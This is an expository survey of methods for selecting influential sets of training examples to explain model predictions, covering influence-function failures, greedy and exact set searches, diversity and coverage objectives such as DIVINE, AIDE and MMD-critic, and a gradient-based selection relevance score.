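Checking every possible set usually takes too long. With 100 examples and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion candidates. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking them all would take roughly 200 days at a microsecond per set. The usual shortcut is to assume that effects add up. The influence function of a set is then the sum of its members' scores, so the set with the highest total is the top k examples in the ranking. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek,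 2026) notes that this rule ignores interactions between training examples.

Some models have no interactions between training examples for the ranking to ignore. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers a support vector machine, a classifier with a setting C that caps the weight of each training example. If C is small enough, the prediction is a sum with one term per example, and no term depends on the other examples. The smallest set of labels that an attacker must flip to reverse the prediction is then exactly the top of the ranking. This result covers label changes, but for removing examples, Hu and colleagues prove that taking the top of the ranking can fail even in linear regression.

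### A line through five points

In an invented example, we fit a straight line to five points by least squares and measure how the line's height at x = 0, originally −1.4, changes when we remove points. A positive effect means that removing the points raises the line at x = 0.

| Point | x | y | Leverage h | Effect estimated by the influence function | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
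| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| 5 | 2 | −10 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.70 |

A point's leverage, h, measures how much its y value can move the fitted line at that point. Point 1 has a leverage of 0.6, so raising its y value by 1 would raise the line at x = −2 by 0.6. The actual effect of removing a point is the influence estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h). The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full training set, including the removed point's contribution. It is too small by a factor of 2.5 for points 1 and 5, but only 1.25 for point 3. As a result, the influence function ranks point 2 above point 1, although removing point 1 has the larger effect. Hu and colleagues prove that this error can make the influence function miss even the single most influential example. Outliers often have high leverage, so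 the largest errors tend to occur for the examples that matter most to the search.

If we corrected for leverage and ranked the points by their actual individual effects, the top two would be points 5 and 1. Removing both raises the line by 1.40, less than the 1.70 from removing point 5 alone. Hu et al. call this cancellation. Both points start below the line and pull it down. Removing point 5 tilts the line so that it passes below point 1, which then pulls it up, so removing point 1 as well undoes part of the gain.

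The best pair is points 1 and 2. Their individual effects are 0.40 and 0.34, but removing both raises the line by 3.07, an example of amplification. The two points sit close together on the left, and either one alone largely keeps that end of the line in place. When both are removed, the line fitted to the remaining points tilts steeply.

For identical copies, amplification has an exact formula. If the training set contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, then removing all of them has

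c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With c = 3 and h = 0.3, this is 3 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 21, where adding up individual effects would give 3. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, the point at which the copies are almost the only data that determine the line in their direction.

With h = 0.001, however, three copies have 3.006 times the effect of one, so adding the individual effects is nearly right. The leverages in an ordinary linear regression sum to the number of parameters, so most are tiny when a model has few parameters and many training examples. Adding then fails mainly for unusual examples and clusters of them.

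### Rescoring after each pick

A natural repair is to update the ranking as the set grows. The adaptive greedy method, which Kuschnig and two co-authors proposed for linear regression in 2021, works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the current training data and score every example.
2. Move the top-ranked example from the training data into the set.
3. Repeat until the set contains k examples.

In the five-point example, the method picks point 5 first. It then refits the line and finds that removing point 1 would now lower it by 0.30, whereas removing point 2 would raise it by 0.34. It therefore picks point 2, for a joint effect of 2.04. This is higher than the 1.40 from ranking by actual effects but well below the best pair's 3.07, because the best pair doesn't include point 5 and the method can't undo its first pick.

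Hu and colleagues prove a version of both outcomes for linear regression with a particular pattern of label errors. When two examples cancel, the method finds the best pair if that pair includes the most influential single example. When examples amplify each other, the most influential single example can lie outside the best set, in which case the method fails at the first step. The positive result covers only sets of two, and they could not readily extend it, partly because it is unclear what cancellation means for three or more examples.

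The team also compared adaptive selection with a single ranking, using linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on a waveform benchmark, and a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. For each of 50 test instances per dataset, they removed the set each method chose, retrained the model, and measured the change. Adaptive selection had the larger average effect on all three datasets at every set size tested, and the larger effect on more of the test instances. In an artificial dataset with two clusters of 50 examples that had opposing effects, the two methods performed similarly until the set size k passed 50. Adaptive selection then did clearly better because it accounted for the first cluster's removal.

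The drawback is that each round requires retraining the model. The linear regression experiments each took less than 20 seconds and the logistic regression 2 minutes, but the neural network took about 28 hours, or roughly 34 minutes per test digit, even though the team saved time by picking five examples at a time and continuing training from the previous model instead of starting again. They also had to average over five networks to even out the randomness of retraining. For a language model, every round would require another training run or an approximation to one, and the whole process would have to be repeated for each output.

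### The smallest set that flips a prediction

We can also fix the change we want and look for the fewest removals that would achieve it, instead of fixing k. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest training set whose removal flips a classifier's decision. Their simpler algorithm starts from the top of the ranking and adds up estimated changes in the predicted probability until the total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. The iterative version approximates the model without that set, rescores the set's members, and searches among them for a smaller set that would still flip the decision.

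They tested both algorithms on logistic regression in five text classification tasks. With word counts as the input, the iterative algorithm reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151 for movie reviews, and from 352 to 134 for essay grading. The smaller sets were somewhat less reliable. For tweets represented by the language model BERT, both algorithms proposed a set for 90% of the test items. Retraining without that set flipped the prediction for 73% of all test items with the simple algorithm and 68% with the iterative one. The iterative algorithm took 2,203 seconds for 1,000 tweets, while the simple one took 8.

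Some predictions depended on a single training example. The essay classifier did not give a top grade to an essay about a brave cyclist, though human graders had. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have reversed the decision. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student could contest the grade by arguing that the memoir essay has no bearing on hers. They also warn that several different sets may each be enough to flip a prediction, in which case no single set can be called the reason for it.

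### An exact search for some regressions

Greedy selection fails because it commits to examples one at a time. Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this for regressions with one coefficient of interest, after removing the part of the data that other variables explain. Each training example then has two numbers. Its score w is its x value times its residual (its distance above or below the fitted line), and its curvature c is its x value squared. If T is the total curvature of the training set, removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

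(sum of w over S) / (T − sum of c over S)

The influence function keeps T in the denominator no matter which examples are removed. Under the exact formula, a set can be influential either because removing it takes away a large total score or because it takes away so much curvature that the remaining data barely determine the coefficient.

Take four examples with a total curvature of 12 and a budget of k = 2.

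| Example | w | c | w + 0.5c | w + 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| D | −6.5 | 4 | −4.5 | −2.9 |

The top two by w are A and B, which give 5/10 = 0.5. The algorithm uses this result to rerank the examples by w + 0.5c, which selects C and A. They give 4.5/5 = 0.9. Reranking by w + 0.9c selects the same pair, so the search stops, and checking all six pairs confirms that 0.9 is the maximum.

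The reranking works because it replaces a comparison of ratios with a comparison of sums. Let η be the best ratio found so far. A set has a higher ratio exactly when the sum of w + ηc over its members exceeds ηT. The k examples with the highest values of w + ηc have the largest possible sum, so if that sum does not exceed ηT, no set of k examples has a ratio above η. Werner Dinkelbach published this method of maximising a ratio in 1967.

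Adaptive greedy selection also finds A and C, so this example shows only that ranking by w fails. Greedy selection fails too if B and C are identical, each with w = 1.5 and c = 5, and D has w = −6 and c = 1. The total curvature is still 12. A has the largest individual effect, 3/11 = 0.27, compared with 0.21 for B or C. Greedy selection therefore takes A and then either B or C, for a joint effect of 4.5/6 = 0.75, while B and C together have an effect of 3/2 = 1.5. The exact algorithm also starts with A and either B or C, but when it reranks by w + 0.75c, B and C each score 5.25 and A scores only 3.75, so it replaces A with the other.

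In simulated problems small enough to check every set, the algorithm always found the best one. With a million examples and k = 100,000, it typically took under 200 milliseconds. Konrad and Kuschnig also applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit. Greedy selection often came close to the maximum effect in these trials, but with different examples. In the Mongolian trial, though, it got stuck after one bad choice when searching for the set that would lower the estimated benefit most, and the shortfall grew as k increased. The greedy answer might be enough for a user who only wants to know how fragile an estimate is, but an explanation that names particular examples also needs the right set.

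The exact result does not extend to language models. It requires the effect of removing examples to be written as a ratio of two sums, where each example's curvature is a single number. In a language model, curvature is the full Hessian matrix, which changes as the parameters change. Konrad and Kuschnig say that non-linear quantities may need approximation. Their one application to text keeps a language model's sentence representations frozen and fits a one-coefficient regression to the similarity between them, so the predictions being explained come from the regression.

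### How badly does adding fail in neural networks?

The counterexamples show that adding individual effects can fail to predict a set's effect, but not how often it fails. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that adding can work well. The researchers trained networks on many random subsets of the training images, then fitted a linear function for each test image that predicts a network's output from which training images were present. The predicted effect of removing a set is the sum of its images' individual weights. They checked these predictions by removing sets of 10 to 1,280 images and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images. The test included the sets with the highest predicted effects as well as more typical ones.

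These weights come from retraining, though, which takes much more compute than influence scores. The correlation can also be high over many sets even if the top-ranked set isn't the best of its size. In the five-point example, the right answer depended on a few high-leverage points, and a few such points would hardly affect a correlation across thousands of ordinary ones.

The weights also depend on how much training data the random subsets contain. For one test image, weights fitted on subsets with 10% of the data revealed a group of near-duplicates that weights fitted on 50% subsets did not. Ilyas and colleagues suspect that smaller subsets reveal the influence of larger groups. A simple calculation supports this, because an image's own contribution is easier to detect when the subset contains no copies of it. If an image has four near-duplicates in the training data, all four are missing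 from about 6% of the 50% subsets but from about 66% of the 10% subsets.

### One set to remove, another to read

Copies of a training example have opposite values depending on whether the set will be removed from the training data or used alone for training. Tailor and colleagues define two measures that make this difference precise. Information loss is the rise in uncertainty about a prediction when a set is removed from the training data. Information gain is the fall in uncertainty when a model trains on that set alone. They measure both using an approximate statistical model of the network, in which uncertainty is expressed as a variance.

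Suppose this variance is 1 with no relevant documents, 1/2 with one document and 1/3 with two identical copies. The change in information is half the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two variances. Adding the first copy gains 0.35, and adding the second gains 0.20. Removing one of the two copies loses 0.20, and removing the remaining one loses 0.35. The second copy is therefore worth less than the first in a set for reading but more in a set for removal, so no single selection rule can treat the pair correctly for both.

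But information gain does not fully capture what a reader needs. Tailor and colleagues prove that with very noisy data, both measures approach a sum over examples, so a second copy of an example counts almost as much as the first, even though a reader gains nothing from it.

The sets also differ in length. Across the five tasks and two kinds of input, the iterative algorithm of Yang and colleagues returned sets that averaged between 134 and 569 examples. Some predictions flipped after one removal, but most sets would be far too long for explanation tools, which display five or ten examples. A user can still judge how fragile a prediction is from the number of removals needed, without reading the examples.

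Amplification also limits what a developer can learn when removing documents doesn't change the output. If she deletes the five top-ranked documents and the model still repeats the conspiracy theory, those five may still have contributed to the original answer, because the remaining copies could be enough to produce it.

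## How can influence and representativeness be balanced under a fixed budget?

A selection rule needs a criterion besides influence to avoid outliers and repetition. Researchers have used two, which are easy to confuse. Diversity measures how far the selected examples lie from one another. Representativeness, or coverage, measures how well they stand in for the candidates left out. Both discourage near-duplicates, but diversity favors outliers while representativeness discourages them.

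An invented pool of 100 candidates contains 60 documents about tax, 39 about pensions and one garbled file. Two documents on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8, and two on different subjects have a similarity of 0.2. The garbled file has a similarity of 0 to everything else, and every item has a similarity of 1 to itself. To measure the coverage of two selected items, we take each candidate's similarity to the closer one and add up the 100 values.

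| Pair selected | Similarity between the two | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two tax documents | 0.8 | 56.2 |
| One tax, one pensions | 0.2 | 79.6 |
| One tax, one garbled file | 0 | 57.0 |
| One pensions, one garbled file | 0 | 44.4 |

A rule that rewards only diversity selects the garbled file, because it differs most from the other document selected. Rewarding coverage instead leads to one document on each subject, since the garbled file represents no other document. Schoenegger and Roth object to diversity because it favors outliers, which already fill many of the top places in an influence ranking. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) concede in *DIVINE* that their diversity-based method would select a varied set of outliers if outliers were the influential examples.

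### From search results to prototypes

Search engines ran into the problem of redundancy long before anyone explained language models with training data. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance. It builds a list one document at a time, always adding the document with the highest value of

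λ · sim(document, query) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity to any document already selected)

With λ = 1 this is an ordinary relevance ranking, and with λ = 0 only novelty counts. For example, after the first document is chosen, a near-copy of it might have a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to it of 0.95, while a document on another aspect of the subject has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. At λ = 0.9, the near-copy scores higher, 0.70 to 0.53. At λ = 0.7, the other document scores higher, 0.39 to 0.33. At λ = 0.1, both score lower than an irrelevant document with a relevance of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.

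Carbonell and Goldstein advise users to start with λ near 0.3 to survey a subject, then reformulate the query and raise λ to about 0.7 to focus on the important part. In their test on 50 articles whose sentences assessors had marked as relevant or not, summaries built with λ at 1, 0.7 and 0.3 did not differ significantly in their share of relevant sentences. The rule only reorders documents that a search engine has already retrieved as relevant, which limits how irrelevant its choices can be when λ is low. But it doesn't measure how well the selected documents represent the rest, so it can produce a varied list that represents them badly.

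Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, work on representativeness directly. Their method, MMD-critic, summarises a whole dataset with prototypes, which are typical examples chosen so that their distribution matches the dataset's as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a set S of k examples from a dataset of n, minimising its square is the same as maximising

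(2/nk) · Σ sim(u, v) over u in the dataset and v in S − (1/k²) · Σ sim(u, v) over u and v in S

The first part rewards similarity to the data, and the second penalises similarity within the set. In the invented pool, the expression is 0.39 for one document on each subject, 0.22 for two tax documents, and 0.07 for a tax document paired with the garbled file.

Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, so MMD-critic adds a second list of "criticisms", examples that the prototypes fail to capture. The garbled file would be an obvious candidate. Readers who see it in a separate list know to treat it as an exception, which they could not tell from a single list chosen by a diversity or coverage rule. However, the prototypes depend only on the data, not on any model or output, so the same two documents would have to explain both an answer about pensions and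 one about tax. The method therefore needs influence scores before it can explain an output.

### Adding a second term to influence

DIVINE, the method of Bhatt and colleagues, combines the two in one sum. Among all sets S of k training examples, it looks for the one that maximises

Σ I(i) over i in S + γ · R(S)

where I(i) is the influence score of example i, with positive scores for helpful examples, R rewards variety or coverage, and γ sets the exchange rate between them. They offer three versions of R:

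- Sum-redundancy subtracts the similarities between the selected examples from a constant. This is a pure diversity term, and the paper uses it for most experiments.
- Facility location is the coverage total from the first table, taken over the whole training set.
- The MMD version is the expression for prototypes above. With a very large γ, it recovers Kim and her co-authors' prototypes.

They compared the three, with a budget of five, on an artificial dataset of 2,050 points in a plane that formed two large clouds and a small cluster of 50. Sum-redundancy spread its choices across the plane. Facility location chose points near the centres of the clouds, but three of its five lay close together. A near-duplicate adds almost nothing to coverage but isn't penalised, so a high influence score is enough to get it selected. The MMD version avoided this redundancy but missed the small cluster.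 That omission was reasonable under the MMD criterion, since the cluster held about 2% of the points and would have taken up a fifth of the budget.

In another check, the team trained a classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens using only 100 images. Images chosen by influence alone gave an accuracy of 48.19%. Adding facility location gave 48.75%, adding MMD 65.00%, and adding sum-redundancy 99.44%, close to the 99.72% from all 13,007 training images. The most influential images were sevens in two styles, so the diversity term probably helped by bringing in more ones. This result favours diversity over representativeness, but only for training a new model. The team gives no figure for 100 random digits, which might have done well on such an easy task.

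Selecting for diversity can also reveal a second pattern behind a model's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues looked for the law students whose records did most to make a model less accurate for one sex than for the other. The eight most influential students had all passed their first year, and most were men with low admission test scores. Adding sum-redundancy kept three of those students and replaced the other five with women who had high grades but had failed.

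Choosing γ is the hard part because influence scores and similarities have different units, so there is no natural value, and one that suits one model may be useless for another. Bhatt and colleagues suggest two ways to set it. The user can decide how much influence to give up, say 10%, and choose γ to match. For a classifier of clothing photographs, giving up 10% of the influence made a set of four examples 50% more diverse. Alternatively, the user can try values from 0.0001 to 100,000 and keep the one that puts the selected examples furthest apart on average. Their software does this by default.

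The second way does not account for how much influence is lost. Schoenegger and Roth used it when they applied DIVINE to language models, testing 20 values of γ for each test instance. In their case study, DIVINE favored diversity more strongly than AIDE did, as expected from a weight tuned for distance alone.

AIDE, which Nematov and colleagues developed for classifiers, adds a third ingredient. It looks for the set E of k examples that maximises

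Σ (α · |I(z)| + β · P(z)) over z in E + γ · D(E)

P is proximity, the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of example z and the test instance. D is diversity, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs in the set. AIDE uses proximity to handle outliers, since an example that ranks high for every test instance usually bears little resemblance to the one being explained and so gets a low P. A mislabelled example that closely resembles the test instance keeps its rank, whereas RelatIF would lower it because of the example's high loss.

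Nematov and colleagues chose the weights α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 by trial and error. They found that raising β suppressed outliers and that γ made little difference as long as it was not zero. The formula helps explain the second finding, because it sums influence and proximity over the set but averages diversity over pairs. Five examples form ten pairs, so replacing an exact copy of another example with something completely unlike it raises D by at most 0.1, if the remaining similarities stay the same. This adds at most 0.05 to the objective, a gain that disappears if the replacement's proximity is just over 0.06 lower than the copy's. With weights like these, near-duplicates can easily remain in the set, as they did in Schoenegger and Roth's case study.

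### Matching the examples to the user's intent

AIDE also changes what it shows according to why the user is asking. It first splits the training examples into four lists by label and the sign of their influence. Positive influence here means that the example supports the prediction.

| List | Influence | Label compared with the prediction | Shown when the prediction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | positive | same | correct, ambiguous or wrong |
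| Support by contrast | positive | different | correct or wrong |
| Oppose | negative | different | ambiguous or wrong |
| Oppose by contrast | negative | same | wrong |

Within each list, AIDE keeps only the examples with extreme scores. The cut-off for positive scores is the upper quartile plus three times the interquartile range (the distance between the upper and lower quartiles), and negative scores have a matching cut-off. AIDE then builds the set one example at a time, each time adding the example that raises the objective most.

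Someone who accepts the prediction wants to know whether the model has learned a sensible pattern, so AIDE shows similar cases with the same label and contrasting cases that show where the label changes. For an ambiguous input, it shows the evidence for each answer side by side. Someone investigating an error sees all four lists, because the cause may be a mislabelled item or a misleading pattern in the data.

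Nematov and colleagues illustrate the second cause with a known example, a model that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. If this model labels a husky in snow as a wolf, the support list should contain wolves in snow, which look like good evidence. The support-by-contrast list should contain huskies without snow. The oppose list should contain huskies in snow, because the model learned from them that snow does not rule out a husky. The user can see the pattern only by comparing the lists, since a single ranking by helpfulness might show only wolves.

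This design gives users more to read. AIDE selects k examples for each list, so a user sees up to 2k examples when the prediction is correct and up to 4k when it is wrong. The lists also require class labels, which answers written by a language model don't have. Schoenegger and Roth removed this part of AIDE when they adapted it, keeping influence, proximity and diversity.

### Coverage and the greedy guarantee

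The coverage total in the tax and pensions example is known as the facility location function:

F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈S sim(i, j)

The name "facility location" comes from a planning problem in which a company with money for k warehouses wants every customer to be close to one. Here the selected examples are the warehouses and the candidates are the customers. Only the selected example that best represents a candidate counts toward that candidate's coverage, so a second example that represents the same candidates adds little. In the invented pool, the first tax document brings coverage to 56.0. Another tax document would add 0.2, while a pensions document would add 23.6.

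The pensions document would have contributed 43.4 if it had come first. This is a case of diminishing returns. The gain from adding an example j to a set S, Δ(j | S) = F(S ∪ {j}) − F(S), never grows as S grows, a property called submodularity.

Diminishing returns make a simple search reliable. Finding the best five of 100 candidates by brute force means checking about 75 million sets. Greedy selection, which adds whichever example has the largest gain, needs only 490 evaluations. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The argument is short:

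1. At any stage, compare the current coverage with that of the best set of k. Adding all k members of the best set would close the gap.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the gains those k members would bring separately add up to at least their joint gain. At least one of them would therefore close 1/k of the gap by itself.
3. The greedy choice has the largest gain of all, so it closes at least as much.
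4. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, and this is always less than 1/e.

The bound is slightly better for small budgets, at 67% for k = 5 and 65% for k = 10. It describes the worst case, and greedy selection usually does much better.

The proof also requires that adding an example never reduces coverage, which is true of facility location when similarities are not negative. Bhatt and colleagues cite the guarantee for DIVINE too, but their default diversity term falls with each new example, which brings more similarity into the set. The guarantee therefore applies to that version only if each example's influence outweighs the penalty it adds, which is impossible for harmful examples because their scores are negative.

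### Trading coverage for influence

Schoenegger and Roth build influence into the greedy step itself. They take the 100 examples at the top of a ranking and give each one a cost c between 1 and 100, where a higher rank means a lower cost. At each step, they add the example with the largest value of

(Δ(j | S) + 1)^λ / cⱼ^(1−λ)

Only cost matters at λ = 0, which gives the top-ranked selection, and only coverage matters at λ = 1. Adding 1 to the gain keeps the numerator above zero when an example adds no coverage. At λ = 0.5, the rule ranks examples in the same order as (Δ + 1)/c, so it favors those that add the most coverage per unit of cost.

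Suppose there are four candidates and a budget of two. Examples a and b are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, c and d have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The costs are 1 for a, 1.2 for b, 2 for c and 4 for d.

The rule picks a first at every λ below 1, and a and b tie at λ = 1. Once a is in the set, b adds only 0.1 to coverage, by raising its own best similarity from 0.9 to 1. Examples c and d would each add 1.4. For c, 0.9 of that comes from representing itself and 0.5 from representing d. The scores for the second pick are as follows.

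| λ | b | c | d | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | b |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.44 | b |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.77 | c |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.62 | 1.36 | c |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.40 | c or d |

The selection changes from the near-duplicate to c at a λ of about 0.40. This raises total coverage from 2.2 to 3.5, where 4 would mean that every candidate had an exact copy in the set.

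For λ below 1, the rule is not plain greedy selection on F, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee does not directly cover it. In this example, λ = 0.25 gives 63% of the best possible coverage, below the 75% that the proof guarantees for a budget of two. The rule is designed to give up some coverage to gain influence, so this shortfall is not a flaw. But without a guarantee that directly applies, nobody can say in advance how far a selection will fall short of the best balance of the two.

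λ is easier to use than DIVINE's γ because it always runs from 0 to 1 and does not need tuning for each test instance. Its effect still depends on the ranking, though, because the costs come from the influence scores by linear rescaling. If the scores are evenly spaced, the second example costs 2 and the last 100, so influence matters a great deal. If one outlier scores 10 and the other 99 examples score between 1 and 2, the outlier costs 1 and everything else costs between 89 and 100. The outlier is then very hard to displace from first place, and coverage decides most of the remaining places.

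Schoenegger and Roth tried several values of λ on the test instance whose top five documents included very similar prompts. Two of the redundant documents remained with λ = 0.25, and only one with 0.5 or 0.75. With λ = 1, the selection shared no document with the original five, so pure coverage can discard even the example with the strongest estimated effect. This is a single case, but the worked example behaves similarly.

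Whether two examples are redundant depends on how a method measures similarity. DIVINE compares inputs, AIDE compares internal representations, and Schoenegger and Roth's rule compares gradients. Gradient similarity reflects how similarly two documents affect the model, which may not match how similar they seem to a reader. In the case study, the facility location rule improved coverage among both gradients and embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), so the choice of measure may not have mattered much there.

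### What a budget of k documents leaves out

All of these methods measure the budget in examples, which suits images better than text. At 250 words a minute, five posts of 40 words take less than a minute to read, while five documents of 2,000 words take 40 minutes. Bhatt and colleagues recommend showing at most five examples, reasoning that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, but five long documents contain far more than five items. The "cost" in Schoenegger and Roth's rule measures low influence, not reading time.

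A budget in words would change which examples are worth choosing. Suppose c in the worked example has 1,000 words and d has 100. Both add 1.4 to coverage, so d gives the same gain with a tenth of the reading, yet the rule prefers c at every setting below 1. Carbonell and Goldstein had already limited their summaries to a tenth or a quarter of the original article's length, and selected sentences rather than whole documents. Showing excerpts would also save time for readers of explanations, but an influence score applies to the whole training example, and the sentence a reader finds most striking may have contributed little to that score.

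A fixed budget also gives every output the same number of examples, however many sources of support it has. In the worked example, the second pick adds 1.4 to coverage, but the best candidate left after a and c adds only 0.4. A tool could stop when the gain falls below a threshold, which would give a short list for an output with one clear source of support and a longer list for an output with several.

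The candidate pool sets a harder limit, because no value of λ can bring in an example from outside it. Schoenegger and Roth's 100 candidates are about 0.1% of the examples they ranked. A coverage rule protects against a single outlier, but if 70 of the 100 candidates are documents that rank high for almost any output, it will treat them as a large group that needs a representative. Duplicates have a similar effect, since 50 copies of one page count as 50 candidates to cover. The pool may be one reason why, in Schoenegger and Roth's benchmark, selections from the 100 most influential examples did worse than random ones at every setting of λ when the ranking came from a gradient-based method.

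AIDE selects candidates with a cut-off, so the size of the pool varies with the influence scores. These scores have much longer tails than a normal distribution, so some examples pass the upper cut-off. If the scores were normally distributed, only about one in 850,000 would pass, and a training set of 86,600 would probably supply no candidates. An empty pool would still be informative, because it would mean that no training example stood out.

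Widening the pool lets in relevant examples that the ranking had placed too low, but it also lets in thousands that have almost no influence on the output. If the pool were the whole training set and λ = 1, the first pick would be the most typical document in the data, and it would be the same for every output.

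## How can a selection be scored without retraining the model?

Checking whether a new selection rule chooses better sets requires a way to score them. Retraining would be the most direct test, but there are too many sets. For the DataInf ranking alone, Schoenegger and Roth compare 26 strategies and settings at four budgets, on 1,000 test instances and three models, or about 300,000 selections. Their selection relevance score requires no training runs because it uses only gradients, which they had already computed to rank the examples.

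### Rebuilding the test gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the test instance, and let A be a matrix whose k columns are the gradients of the selected examples. If each example gets a weight, and t is the list of weights, then At is the weighted sum of the selected gradients. The score measures how closely this sum can rebuild g:

‖g‖² / ‖g − At‖²

The score divides the squared length of the test gradient g by the squared length of the reconstruction error. Schoenegger and Roth report this ratio in decibels, or ten times its base-10 logarithm. The squared error is a tenth of ‖g‖² at 10 dB, a hundredth at 20 dB, and ten times ‖g‖² at −10 dB. The score has no upper limit because a single exact copy of the test instance can reconstruct g perfectly.

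A reconstruction made entirely of zeros would score 0 dB, since its error is g itself. Schoenegger and Roth take a score below 0 dB to mean that the selected examples fail to convey relevant information.

For a group of test instances, the formula divides the average squared gradient length by the average squared error, which gives bad reconstructions a lot of weight. Suppose two test gradients both have length 1, and their squared errors are 0.1 and 10. Their separate scores are +10 dB and −10 dB, but the combined score is −7 dB.

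The baseline also changes when the paper combines its four budgets into one figure, the area under the curve of scores. If the area runs from k = 1 to k = 25, a strategy that scores 0 dB at every budget has an area of 24, which is 13.8 dB. Random selections get 10.95 dB on this scale, which is below the baseline even though it is well above 0 dB.

The gradients cover only the LoRA layers, and a random projection compresses each one to 8,192 numbers. That is still enough to make accidental matches rare, since ten random directions in that space can rebuild only about 0.12% of ‖g‖² on average, or 0.005 dB. But random projection may not be the best way to compress gradients. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth found that a greedily chosen subset of model components captured the influence information needed for a retrieval task better than either random projection or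 the full gradient. Some parts of a gradient may therefore be of little use for identifying which training examples matter, yet the score requires a selection to rebuild all of them.

### Weights that are non-negative and sum to one

Least squares gives the weights with the smallest possible error. When no selected gradient is a combination of the others, the solution is

t* = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀg

These weights can never score below 0 dB, because setting them all to zero is always allowed and gives 0 dB. All the negative scores in the paper come from two constraints that Schoenegger and Roth add.

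The first constraint is that no weight may be negative, which prevents irrelevant examples from cancelling each other out. Suppose g = (1, 0) and the selected gradients are (0.1, 1) and (0, 1). Both are at or near right angles to g, but ten times the first minus ten times the second is exactly g, so unconstrained least squares would give this selection an infinite score. With non-negative weights, the best fit uses a little of the first gradient and none of the second, and scores 0.04 dB. In preliminary experiments on real selections, unconstrained least squares made 39% of the weights negative.

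The second constraint is that the weights sum to one, so that readers can interpret them as each example's relative importance. To satisfy both constraints, Schoenegger and Roth first solve least squares and then project the solution onto the nearest list of weights that is non-negative and sums to one. The standard way to find this list is to subtract the same number from every weight and replace any negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the total is one. If the positive weights add up to less than one, the number is negative and every weight rises.

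The score worked as intended in the toy example with test gradient (1, 0.2). The candidates were the outlier A = (5, 12), the near-duplicates B = (1, 0.1) and C = (1, 0.12), and a complementary example with gradient (0, 1).

| Selection | Least-squares weights | Weights after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, top two by raw influence | 0.007, 0.965 | 0.021, 0.979 | 14.6 dB |
| B and C, top two after normalising | −4, 5 | 0, 1 | 22.1 dB |
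| C and the complementary example | 1, 0.08 | 0.96, 0.04 | 24.6 dB |

B and C together score the same as C would alone. The outlier lowers the score, while the complementary example raises it, even though that example would rank last by influence. We could not see these effects by scoring the examples one at a time.

### The same constraints on hidden representations

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) had already used both constraints, but to approximate a test input's hidden representation. This is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input and that its last layer uses to compute the output. The paper's method, SimplEx, approximates it with a weighted mix of the hidden representations of reference examples, which the paper calls the corpus.

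The model's last layer must be linear, so that the weights used to mix the reference examples' representations also apply to their outputs. Suppose a medical model gives one reference patient a risk score of 2 and another a score of −1, before any conversion to probabilities. If a new patient's representation is 0.7 of the first patient's plus 0.3 of the second's, the new patient's score must be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. When no mix matches exactly, SimplEx uses the closest one. The distance between that mix and the new patient's representation is called the corpus residual. A large residual shows that the reference examples cannot explain the input, and the size of the residual limits how wrong the mixed output can be.

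The weights in SimplEx sum to one for a mathematical reason. The last layer usually adds a constant to its output, so a weighted sum of outputs includes that constant multiplied by the total of the weights. The sum therefore matches the layer's output for the weighted mix only if the weights total one. This reason doesn't apply to gradients, where doubling the learning rate doubles every example's effect on the parameters without changing which examples support the output. If readers only need weights they can compare, a tool could fit non-negative weights of any total, compute the score, and then divide the weights by their total for display.

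SimplEx also finds the best allowed weights directly, by solving the constrained problem as a whole, rather than solving least squares and then projecting.

In SimplEx, the reference examples need not come from the training data. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a doctor might prefer patients they know, who may not be in that data. A close reconstruction therefore shows how the model relates a new case to the reference examples, but not what the model learned from them. A high selection relevance score is closer to evidence of influence, because it shows that training on the selected examples would push the parameters much as training on the test instance would. It does not show that those examples produced the output, so Schoenegger and Roth treat relevance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

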